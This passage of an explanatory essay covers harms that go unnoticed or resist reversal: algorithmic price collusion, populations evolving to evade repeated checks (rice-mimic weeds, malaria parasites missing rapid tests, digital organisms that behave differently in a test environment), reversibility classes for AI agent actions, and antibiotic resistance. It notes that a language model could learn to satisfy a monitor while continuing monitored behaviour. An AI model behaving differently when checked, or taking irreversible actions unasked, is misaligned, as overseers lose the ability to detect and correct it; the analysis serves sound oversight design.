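A harm can be large in total and still give no victim a reason to investigate. Suppose petrol stations earn a margin of 8 cents on each litre, and a change in how they set prices raises that margin by 15%. A driver who buys 50 litres pays 60 cents more. If ten million drivers each fill up 40 times a year, each loses €24 and together they lose €240 million. Changes in the price of oil can easily move a driver's yearly fuel bill by more than €24, so most drivers would never suspect anything.

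Economists have studied whether software could produce price rises of this kind without anyone intending it. The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano and colleagues, in which simulated sellers set prices over many rounds. Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it has just used:

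new value = (1 − α)·old value + α·(profit + δ·best value in the next round)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ the weight on future profit. The program tries many prices at random at first, then gradually settles on those with the highest values. It has no model of regulators or customers, so it has low capability in the sense used here. It cannot send messages to its rival and has no instructions to cooperate.

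The sellers nevertheless reached prices above the competitive level, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to undercut the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how the rival cut its price in response, and how both sellers then slowly raised their prices back to the higher level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels enforce their agreed prices.

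A replication, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It also finds high prices, and confirms that a one-round undercut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But it calculates that each seller's best possible deviation against its partner's fixed strategy would raise profit by 17.5% on average. The high prices last because neither program ever tries its best deviation. The coordination is also specific to each pair, since it falls by 80% when the experimenters match programs that learned in separate runs.

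It is less clear whether such programs threaten real markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates Calvano and colleagues' result as only "weak positive" evidence. It also describes a simulation with a more advanced learning method, in which profits fell quickly as more firms joined but were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), the effect disappears if the programs keep trying enough random prices, and there is little evidence that Q-learning is an especially important or widespread way of setting prices.

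The dispute over punishment affects whether harm is noticed, because some proposed tests look for retaliation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices without retaliating, so these tests would miss them. Checking the prices themselves is also difficult. A price of €10 may be competitive for a seller whose costs are €9 but far too high for one whose costs are €6, and an outsider often doesn't know the seller's costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which an audit wrongly clears high prices for this reason.

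### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where a public body collects fuel prices from petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

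Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The study therefore based its estimates on whether a brand's headquarters seemed to be encouraging adoption, judged by the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report in a summary that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Margins did not rise when only some adopted, and a station with no local competitor gained nothing. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had only helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained too.

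The estimates may mix two effects, because a brand that promoted the software in 2017 may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors put the average increase at 9%, and the increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software at 28%. Clark and Ershov add that they have no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company and do not know whether competing stations were using the same software.

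Germany's price data made the harm easier for researchers to detect, but may also have helped cause it, because the software can use the same data to learn and to track competitors' prices.

### Rents and the courts

American enforcement has concentrated on rented housing, and especially on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data, such as actual rents and occupancy rates, in ways that aligned their prices. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting liability. The company agreed to a court-appointed monitor, and to stop marketing software that uses competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases. Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic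 Pricing Coordination* reports that Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes, became the fifth defendant to settle in July 2026, also without admitting wrongdoing.

Renters had also brought class actions, starting in late 2022. Class actions work well for thinly spread harms because one case can combine thousands of losses that are each too small to justify a lawsuit. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements with RealPage and landlords.

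Other cases continue. A group of states told a federal court that RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department does not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge in Washington, DC, has cancelled the March 2027 date for the city's trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. California, New York and Connecticut passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and New Jersey did so in 2026. Federal appeals courts disagree about when competitors who use the same pricing platform are liable, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*.

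The RealPage cases depend on landlords having shared private data through one company, which gave investigators contracts and data flows to examine. Separate programs that learn to charge high prices by watching the market would leave no such evidence. *Learning to Charge More* notes that this kind of pricing is generally lawful, because the legal definition of collusion requires an agreement. A regulator who detected the harm might still have no legal power to stop it.

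## How weak optimisers come to evade detection

A lag or a poor gauge can hide a harm whether or not anyone is looking for it. A harm can also become hard to find because people keep looking for it in the same way. The second seems to require cunning, because to hide, one has to know that somebody is looking, and a process with no model of its overseers cannot know that. If this were right, low capability would rule out one way for a harm to escape notice, and premise 3 of the claim would be partly true.

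Selection can make a population harder to detect without any knowledge of the observer, whereas the argument describes how people hide things. Suppose a check removes every member it detects. If the ones it misses reproduce and pass on the trait that saved them, the population will be slightly harder to detect at the next check.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose a population contains a detectable kind of variant and an undetectable kind, and both reproduce equally well. In each round, a check removes half of the detectable kind and none of the undetectable kind, and the survivors then multiply until the population is back to its old size. Each round therefore doubles the odds of the undetectable kind, meaning the number of undetectable variants for every detectable one. More generally, if the check removes a fraction d of the detectable kind, the odds after n rounds are

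starting odds / (1 − d)^n

If each check removes half of the detectable kind (d = 0.5), and the odds of the undetectable kind to the detectable kind start at one to a million, they rise to about one to a thousand after 10 rounds, about even after 20 and about a thousand to one after 30. A stricter check brings the odds to even sooner. This takes six rounds if the check removes 90% of the detectable kind each time, and about 131 if it removes 10%.

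Meanwhile, the people running the check have reason to think it is working, because it removes less of the population over time. The first round removes half. After 20 rounds, a round removes about a quarter, and after 30, about one in 2,000, although the population has not shrunk. The response itself therefore pushes c, the strength of the reading in the three-number model, towards zero.

Undetectable variants may also reproduce less. If they leave a fraction s fewer offspring, each round multiplies their odds by (1 − s)/(1 − d), so they spread only if s is smaller than d. If d is 0.5 and s is 0.4, they need 76 rounds to reach even odds, compared with 20 when s is 0. If s is 0.6, they become rarer each round.

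For this process to occur, members of the population must differ in how easily the check detects them, their offspring must inherit the difference, and people must keep using the same check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes similar general conditions for evolution from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: replication, variation and differences in fitness. Here, the check creates the differences in fitness. Slammer did not meet these conditions, because its copies did not vary. Using a check only once also has little effect, since it raises odds of one in a million to just two in a million.

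### Barnyard grass in rice fields

Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds in rice paddies. Its common form sprawls along the ground and usually has red stems, but another form grows upright with green stems, as rice does. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, Kenneth Olsen, a biologist at the university, attributes this resemblance to hand weeding. Asian farmers traditionally pulled up whatever stood out, and over hundreds of generations this favoured plants that looked like the crop.

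In 2019, Olsen and a team led by Longjiang Fan of Zhejiang University published a genetic study of the weed. According to Fan's account for Springer Nature Communities, *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, the team grew more than 800 samples from across China in one experimental paddy in 2017, with three plantings of each, and repeated the experiment with about 250 of them the next year. Growing the plants side by side helps separate inherited differences in shape from the effects of local soil and water. The team also sequenced the genomes of plants that resembled rice and plants that did not.

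The genomes indicate that the rice-like plants descend from ordinary barnyard grass and separated from it about 1,000 years ago. They then went through a bottleneck, a period when few plants left descendants, as one would expect if weeding removed most of them. The parts of the genome under selection contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's build, including *LAZY1*, which controls how widely the shoots spread.

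A thousand years is long enough for very mild selection to work. Suppose weeding removed 2% of the conspicuous plants each year and none of the rice-like ones. With one generation a year, the rice-like form would go from one in a million plants to half of them in less than 700 years.

The evidence linking the change to weeding is more circumstantial. The date falls in the Song dynasty. Farmers may have weeded more intensively then, because the population was growing, the economic centre was moving towards the Yangtze and a fast-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year. In the main rice region of the United States, common barnyard grass is a serious weed, but the rice-like form never became widespread. Olsen speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines, which do not select by appearance. In Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on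 crop mimicry* (2019), Fan compares the process to domestication. The farmers changed the grass by choosing which plants survived, though they were trying to get rid of it.

### Malaria parasites that rapid tests miss

The malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* has responded to a medical test within a couple of decades. The rapid test for malaria is a strip that shows a line when antibodies on it bind to a protein from the parasite, usually one called HRP2. In *Responding to threat of pfhrp2/3 deletions*, a presentation for the World Health Organization (WHO), Cunningham (2025) estimates that more than 400 million rapid tests are used a year, 90% of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

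Some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene, so they cannot make the protein that the test detects. If a clinic treats only patients who test positive, someone carrying such a parasite may go home untreated, and mosquitoes can then pass the infection on. The test's antibodies also bind to a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite is most likely to escape detection if it has lost the genes for both. Losing these genes helps a parasite less where patients often carry several strains at once, because an ordinary strain will turn the test positive and the treatment will attack all of them.

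Ethiopia introduced rapid malaria tests in 2004 and requires a positive test or microscope result before treatment. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities near the country's borders in 2017 and 2018. Each person took two rapid tests from the same finger prick. Both checked for HRP2, and one also checked for LDH, an enzyme the parasite makes.

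At least one test was positive for *P. falciparum* in 2,714 people. In 361 of them (13.3%), LDH was detected but neither test detected HRP2. Genetic analysis of 176 samples with this pattern found that 73% lacked the *hrp2* gene. Multiplying the two percentages gives the survey's main estimate, that tests that detect only HRP2 would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* cases because the parasites lack the gene. The figure was 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella.

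Feleke and colleagues also looked at the DNA beside the missing genes. Reproduction gradually shuffles neighbouring stretches of DNA, so when many parasites share a long identical stretch around a mutation, the mutation has probably spread quickly and recently from one ancestor. They found this pattern around the *hrp2* deletion but not around the *hrp3* deletions, which seem to be older and to have arisen several times.

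Earlier samples show that the necessary variation already existed. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) reports on 74 usable samples collected before rapid tests were in wide use. Two lacked both *hrp2* and *hrp3*, and 21 lacked only *hrp3*. The sample is small and mostly from one area, but if two parasites in 74 carry a trait, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to double only about five times before roughly half the parasites carry it.

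How much of the spread the tests caused is less certain. Feleke and colleagues surveyed people during a single period, so they could not observe selection over time. They also point out that the deletions are very common in South America, where treatment has seldom depended on rapid tests, so some other advantage must be involved. For example, parasites without the genes might cause milder illness, and their hosts might be less likely to seek treatment.

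WHO recommends that a country change its tests when the deletions cause them to miss more than 5% of cases. Cunningham explains that older LDH tests are less likely to detect infections with few parasites. At around 5%, the deletions may begin to cause more missed cases than an LDH test would. Eritrea changed its tests in 2016, and Djibouti and Ethiopia have since done the same.

WHO (2026) reported in April that studies had found deletions in 46 countries, and that tests had missed up to 80% of cases in some countries in the Horn of Africa. *A Countrywide Survey of hrp2/3 Deletions and kelch13 Mutations Co-occurrence in Ethiopia* found that about 22% of 233 samples from seven regions lacked both genes. But WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition* says the deletions are common enough to require new tests only in parts of South America and the Horn of Africa. At the meeting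 where Cunningham spoke, other teams reported that deletions caused false negatives in less than 1% of infections in Kenya and 0.35% in South Sudan. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, a modelling study, predicts that the deletions will spread south from the Horn through East Africa within 20 years.

### Digital organisms in a test environment

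In the third case, the population consisted of computer programs, and the experimenter could examine every step. Avida is a software platform in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) explains that each program contains the instructions for copying itself, and that these populations really evolve because they have heredity, variation and differences in fitness.

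Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster, and he wanted to exclude this effect. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates should therefore never have risen.

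Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

He next gave the test environment random inputs, like those in the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so a lineage that passed by luck could keep benefiting from the task. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage as it ran and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

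Ofria's organisms had no representation of him or of his purpose. Other anecdotes in the collection are similar. When researchers limited the processor time of programs evolved by GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, it produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues chose what they considered the best 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such evasion happens but not how often. A language model may similarly learn during training to satisfy a monitor while continuing the behaviour that the monitor was meant to catch.

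### What a second check can do

In all three cases the evasion worked only against particular checks. Barnyard grass that looks like rice still differs from it genetically, malaria parasites without HRP2 still make LDH, and Ofria's organisms could not avoid a measurement of their actual replication. Selection adapts a population only to checks that have already removed some of its members, whereas a system that planned around its overseers might prepare for a check nobody has used yet. This limit on what weak optimisers can evade is a better reason for confidence than the argument that they cannot evade anything.

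But the second check has to be independent of the first, and that can be hard to judge in advance. HRP3 looked like a backup for HRP2 because the same antibodies bind to both, but over a quarter of the Ethiopian parasites from 2009 had already lost *hrp3* and needed to lose only *hrp2* to evade detection. Random inputs looked like a new test for the digital organisms, but an organism could still pass the test and behave differently afterwards.

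The second check also has to be sensitive. In *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection*, a study of patients in Mizan Aman, Ethiopia, a rapid test missed 26 of 29 *P. falciparum* infections, even though it was also designed to react to other malaria species. Nearly all of these parasites lacked both *hrp* genes, but the missed infections also tended to have fewer parasites. The check also has to avoid false alarms. In the South Sudan survey, 14 samples were positive for LDH and negative for HRP2, but only two had the deletions, and seven contained other species of malaria parasite.

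Regular use of a second check also selects for variants that survive it. Herbicides kill barnyard grass whatever it looks like, but the weed can evolve resistance. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* found multiple resistance mutations among 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 countries.

Rotating checks slows the spread of evasion but may not stop it. Suppose two checks, A and B, alternate, and each removes half of the variants it can detect. Over two rounds, a quarter of the ordinary variants survive, compared with half of those that evade A but not B. The ratio of evaders to ordinary variants therefore doubles every two rounds, instead of every round as it would under A alone. Rotation helps more when evaders leave fewer offspring than ordinary variants. Under A alone, evaders spread unless they leave at least 50% fewer offspring in each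 round, but under rotation a reduction of about 30% is enough to stop them.

Using both checks at once can work better. If people test half the population each round and remove anything that either check detects, a variant that evades only A does no better than an ordinary one, so it has to evade both to gain an advantage. If one variant in a million evades A and, independently, one in a million evades B, only one in a trillion evades both. Cunningham described new malaria tests that put HRP2 and a more sensitive LDH test on separate lines of one strip. In April 2026 WHO approved three tests for LDH, which it describes as a protein that the parasite "cannot easily shed". Losing LDH would probably do the parasite serious harm, because it uses the enzyme to get energy.

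People can also use some measurements that don't affect which members of a population survive. Ofria discovered the evasion because he was also recording replication rates in the main environment, and at that stage those records didn't affect which organisms survived. Malaria surveys can work similarly. WHO's revised method, as Cunningham describes it, allows laboratories to screen blood samples for both HRP2 and LDH, then confirm deletions genetically. If clinics don't wait for these results before treating patients, parasites gain nothing by evading the laboratory's tests. The health ministry can use the results to decide whether the whole country needs a different rapid test.

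Such a measurement is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. The Kenyan team reported that WHO recommends repeating the survey every two years in countries below the threshold. If the odds of the deletions doubled every year, a country at 2% would reach about 7.5% by the next survey. Once a country uses LDH tests to decide whom to treat, selection will also act on LDH, and the country's surveys will need another way to find infections, such as microscopy or genetic tests.

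## Stopping the process and undoing the damage

After detecting a harm, people still have to stop the process and restore what it changed. If they cannot restore it, they may still compensate those who lost out by giving them something they accept instead. Stopping, restoring and compensating can each be mistaken for correcting the harm, but each can succeed while the others fail.

Canada stopped most fishing for northern cod in 1992, but the stock stayed low for decades. At Xerox, restarting a crashed computer didn't help while the worm was still running. The settlements over RealPage's rent software pay renters, but they don't return a household to a flat it left because it couldn't afford the rent. Compensation can even help a process continue, because a company that pays out less each year than the process earns has no financial reason to end it.

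### Five classes of reversibility

The difference between these remedies has become a practical problem for people who run software agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by editing files, changing databases and sending messages. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting such actions into five classes and suggest a rule for how freely the agent may act in each.

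| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at limited cost, that leads to a result the owner accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside body, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time |
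| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore cannot make a leaked document restorable, because the people who read it still know what it said. An action gets its class before the agent takes it, on the assumption that it will succeed as requested. The classes concern recovery from the action's effects, not how to stop the agent. Switching off an agent after it has sent a confidential file prevents further mistakes but does not undo the disclosure.

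Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in R0, and 115 of the other 203 in R4. These labels are drafts. Sufi later reviewed a selection with help from an AI system, and of his 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement came from differing assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it.

Their recovery tests are better evidence than the labels. In one test, a program saved a copy of a text file, an agent edited the file, and somebody else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the file. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, this method changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

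In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the standard undo deleted the table, including the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so anyone who checked only for that would have recorded a perfect recovery. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their work, a simple undo removed a colleague's newer contribution from the current version and left the agent's in place.

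Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weak points and ran them on small artificial examples, so the results do not show how often undo fails in ordinary use. But they do show that undoing a change does more damage the longer the change has been in place, even if the original harm has not grown. Other people build legitimate work on the change over time, and returning to the earlier state destroys that work too.

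### When removing the cause is not enough

People can restore a file directly, but with a lake, a population of bacteria or a set of opinions, they usually have to remove the cause of the damage and hope that the earlier state returns. Sometimes it doesn't, even when the cause is back at its old level. Scientists call this hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

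Suppose the phosphorus in a lake settles at a level equal to the inflow from nearby farms, plus 4 units that the mud releases whenever the level is above 5. With an inflow of 2, the level is 2 and the water is clear. If the inflow rises to 6, the level passes 5, the mud starts releasing phosphorus and the level settles at 10. Cutting the inflow back to 2 brings the level down only to 6, so the mud keeps releasing phosphorus. The farms would have to cut the inflow below 1 to clear the lake, although an inflow of 2 did no harm before.

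A lake can also recover slowly without hysteresis. If the mud released nothing, the lake might still take years to flush itself clean, but it would do so at an inflow of 2. Someone who measures the lake a year after the farms cut back may be unable to tell the two cases apart. A slow recovery needs only time, while hysteresis calls for a larger cut or a different kind of action, such as dredging the mud.

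### The value of keeping an option open

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out a reason to delay actions that may be impossible to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a choice between developing land now and developing it later. Development is permanent, and people will learn more about the value of the untouched land in the meantime.

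Suppose the land is a wetland and there are two periods. Development earns $4 million in the first period and $8 million in the second. Left alone, the wetland is worth $2 million in the first period. In the second, it will turn out to be worth either $14 million or nothing, with equal chances, which gives an average of $7 million.

Developing at once earns $12 million. An owner who must fix a plan for both periods today would earn less by waiting, since preserving the wetland and then developing it yields $10 million, and preserving it throughout yields $9 million on average. But an owner who can wait to decide will keep the wetland if it proves valuable, earning $14 million in the second period, and otherwise develop it, earning $8 million. Waiting is then worth 2 + ½ × 14 + ½ × 8 = $13 million, more than developing at once. This is $3 million more than the best fixed plan that starts with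 waiting, and economists call the difference quasi-option value. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only averages.

Suppose, with the same figures, that the owner could restore a developed wetland for r million dollars. Developing at once would then be worth 4 + ½ × (14 − r) + ½ × 8, or 15 − r/2, million dollars. This is more than the $13 million expected from waiting only if restoration costs less than $4 million.

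Waiting has no extra value if people will learn nothing new, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision. The argument for waiting can also fail when people learn only by acting, as with a drug whose side effects appear only in patients. Somebody also bears the cost of the delay, which in this example is the $2 million lost by not developing in the first period.

After the anthrax attacks in the United States in 2001, Israel restricted a family of antibiotics called quinolones so that they would still work if it needed them against anthrax. In *Drug resistance reversal*, Pennings (2026) reports that use fell by half and that quinolone resistance in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* fell from 12% to 9%, but neither reduction lasted long.

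### Antibiotic resistance and why it should fade

Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria much as rapid tests select for malaria parasites that the tests miss, and the drugs gradually stop working. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, with a range of 1.00 to 1.28 million. This figure counts people who would have lived if their infections had been susceptible to the drugs. A larger figure, 4.71 million, counts those who would have lived if they had had no infection at all. Both figures depend heavily on modelling, because many countries have little data. WHO's surveillance has the same weakness, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. It found resistance in one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023, but 48% of countries did not report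 to it.

There is good reason to expect resistance to fade when people stop using a drug, because resistant bacteria often reproduce more slowly than ordinary bacteria in its absence (a "fitness cost"). They may spend energy on an enzyme they no longer need, or rely on an altered part that works less well. If resistant bacteria leave a fraction s fewer offspring than ordinary bacteria each month, the odds of finding a resistant one are multiplied by 1 − s every month. If s is 5%, resistance would fall from half the population to 1% in about seven and a half years. If s is 0.5%, the same fall would take about 76 years, and if s is zero, it would never happen.

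The growth disadvantage of resistance may also disappear while the drug is still in use. Suppose ordinary bacteria grow at a rate of 100, and a resistance mutation lowers this to 90. A second mutation elsewhere, called a compensatory mutation, might bring the rate back to 99. It often helps only in combination with the first, so bacteria that then lost their resistance might grow at 85. Selection therefore produces hysteresis, because even after the drug is gone, losing either mutation alone would make these bacteria grow more slowly. Ordinary bacteria that survived elsewhere could still replace them, but with an advantage of about 1% instead of 10%.

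### Three attempts to reverse it

Several countries have cut their use of an antibiotic sharply enough to test the expectation. In the UK, doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides during the 1990s. Enne (2001), in *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK*, and her colleagues compared *E. coli* from patients at the Royal London Hospital in 1991 and 1999, with about 360 samples from each year. Prescriptions had fallen from 320,000 a year to 7,000. (Pennings gives counts about ten times higher, but the same fall of roughly 98%.)

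Kronoberg County in Sweden asked its doctors to avoid trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, for two years from October 2004. *Little evidence for reversibility of trimethoprim resistance after a drastic reduction* (Sundqvist and colleagues, 2010) reports on this voluntary restriction. In Finland, doctors tripled their use of erythromycin in the 1980s, according to *Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*, and resistance spread among the streptococci that infect throats and skin. In 1991, national guidelines recommended that doctors use less erythromycin and fewer of the related drugs, the macrolides. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) tracks the results in more than 39,000 bacterial samples.

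| Drug and place | Fall in use | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphonamides, UK | 98% | 39.7% in 1991, 46.0% in 1999 |
| Trimethoprim, Kronoberg | 85% | Almost unchanged after two years |
| Macrolides, Finland | 43% | 16.5% in 1992, 8.6% in 1996 |

The apparent rise in the UK could be chance, since the range for the difference runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 13.3. Accounts of Kronoberg agree that the change was small but differ on its direction. Pennings reports a slight fall there and a slight rise in a neighbouring county that did not take part, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* reports a slight rise in Kronoberg.

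The size of the cut cannot explain these results, because the smallest cut accompanied the only clear fall in resistance. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* describes a proposal that resistance appears once use passes a threshold, and that reversing it requires cutting prescriptions by at least half. The results fit this proposal poorly, because the British and Swedish cuts were far larger than half and the Finnish cut, which accompanied the clear fall, was smaller.

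A better explanation is that the resistance genes were linked to other genes that helped the bacteria. In London, the resistance gene that became more common was *sulII*, which rose from 26.7% to 36.5% of samples while hardly anyone was taking sulphonamides. It sat on large plasmids, loops of DNA that bacteria copy and often pass to one another, and at least some of these plasmids also carried resistance to other drugs. If the sulphonamide gene slows a bacterium's growth by 2%, but a neighbouring gene on the same plasmid gives it a 5% advantage because patients are taking ampicillin, the plasmid spreads and takes the sulphonamide gene with it. Enne and her colleagues considered this linkage the main reason for the result. Bean, Livermore and Hall, in *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, later found that 33 of 38 plasmids with the gene could transfer themselves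 between bacteria.

Linkage mattered in Kronoberg too. Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues studied 320 trimethoprim-resistant samples of *E. coli* from before and during the restriction (*Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae*, 2010). Of these, 78% also resisted ampicillin and 26% resisted nalidixic acid, an older relative of ciprofloxacin. Doctors had replaced trimethoprim with other drugs, including some ciprofloxacin, so the replacements may have favoured some of the same bacteria. The mix of resistance genes hardly changed in two years, which suggests that carrying them puts the bacteria at very little disadvantage. According to a One Health Trust summary (2010), the trial found no detectable loss of fitness. But two years is a short time, and Pennings notes that a sustained reduction in trimethoprim use in England between 2015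 and 2023 did lower resistance, though very slowly.

Finland's experience with trimethoprim makes it unlikely that Finnish doctors or patients were simply better at following advice. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* reports that resistance there rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, and kept rising after the drug was withdrawn. The gene was on a transposon, a stretch of DNA that can insert itself into plasmids and into the bacterium's main chromosome. Erythromycin resistance in streptococci was evidently less entrenched. The odds of resistance fell by about 17% a year between 1992 and 1996, even though doctors were still prescribing more than half as much erythromycin and related drugs as before. But the whole country changed its prescribing, so there was no comparison group, and some of the fall may reflect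 one strain replacing another for unrelated reasons.

Compensating mutations may therefore be an obstacle, but these trials did not show that they are the main one. Pennings lists the conditions for resistance to fade. Resistance must put bacteria at a disadvantage that later mutations have not removed, antibiotic use must actually fall, resistant bacteria must not keep arriving from elsewhere, susceptible bacteria must still exist, and no linked genes can be holding the resistance in place.

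### Where resistance did fade

When these conditions hold, the recovery can be dramatic. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, and within about ten years the resistant parasites had almost disappeared. The parasites that replaced them descended from susceptible ones that had survived in small numbers, so the population still held a stock of its earlier state, rather like a backup. In Vietnam, resistance to another malaria drug, piperaquine, went from above 80% to near zero in a year and a half. Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin on farms in 1995, and resistance in one species of chicken bacteria dropped from about 75% to below 5% within a few years. (Farm producers have often defended such drugs.)

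Pennings looked for successes and warns that failures may go unpublished, so her examples show that reversal is possible but not how often it happens. Some of the reversals are also less complete than they look. In South America, for example, malaria parasites became susceptible to chloroquine again through a new mutation that may make them resistant to piperaquine.

Medicine can also reduce deaths from antibiotic resistance without restoring the old drugs. These deaths fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, although they rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues attribute the fall largely to preventing infections. They forecast that better care for severe infections and wider access to suitable antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against one large group of bacteria could avert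 11 million. Such measures compensate for lost drugs, and people have to keep paying for them as long as resistance lasts.

### The experiment on X's feed

A plasmid can keep a resistance gene in circulation after doctors have stopped using the drug. The list of accounts a user follows on a social network may similarly preserve the influence of a recommendation algorithm after the network stops using it.

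Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people switch such an algorithm on or off. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. In the summer of 2023, the team paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, and some people in each group had to switch while others stayed.

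Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on an index of engagement.

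Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite shift. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched and those who stayed differed by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index of opinions, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because this group was three times as large as the other.

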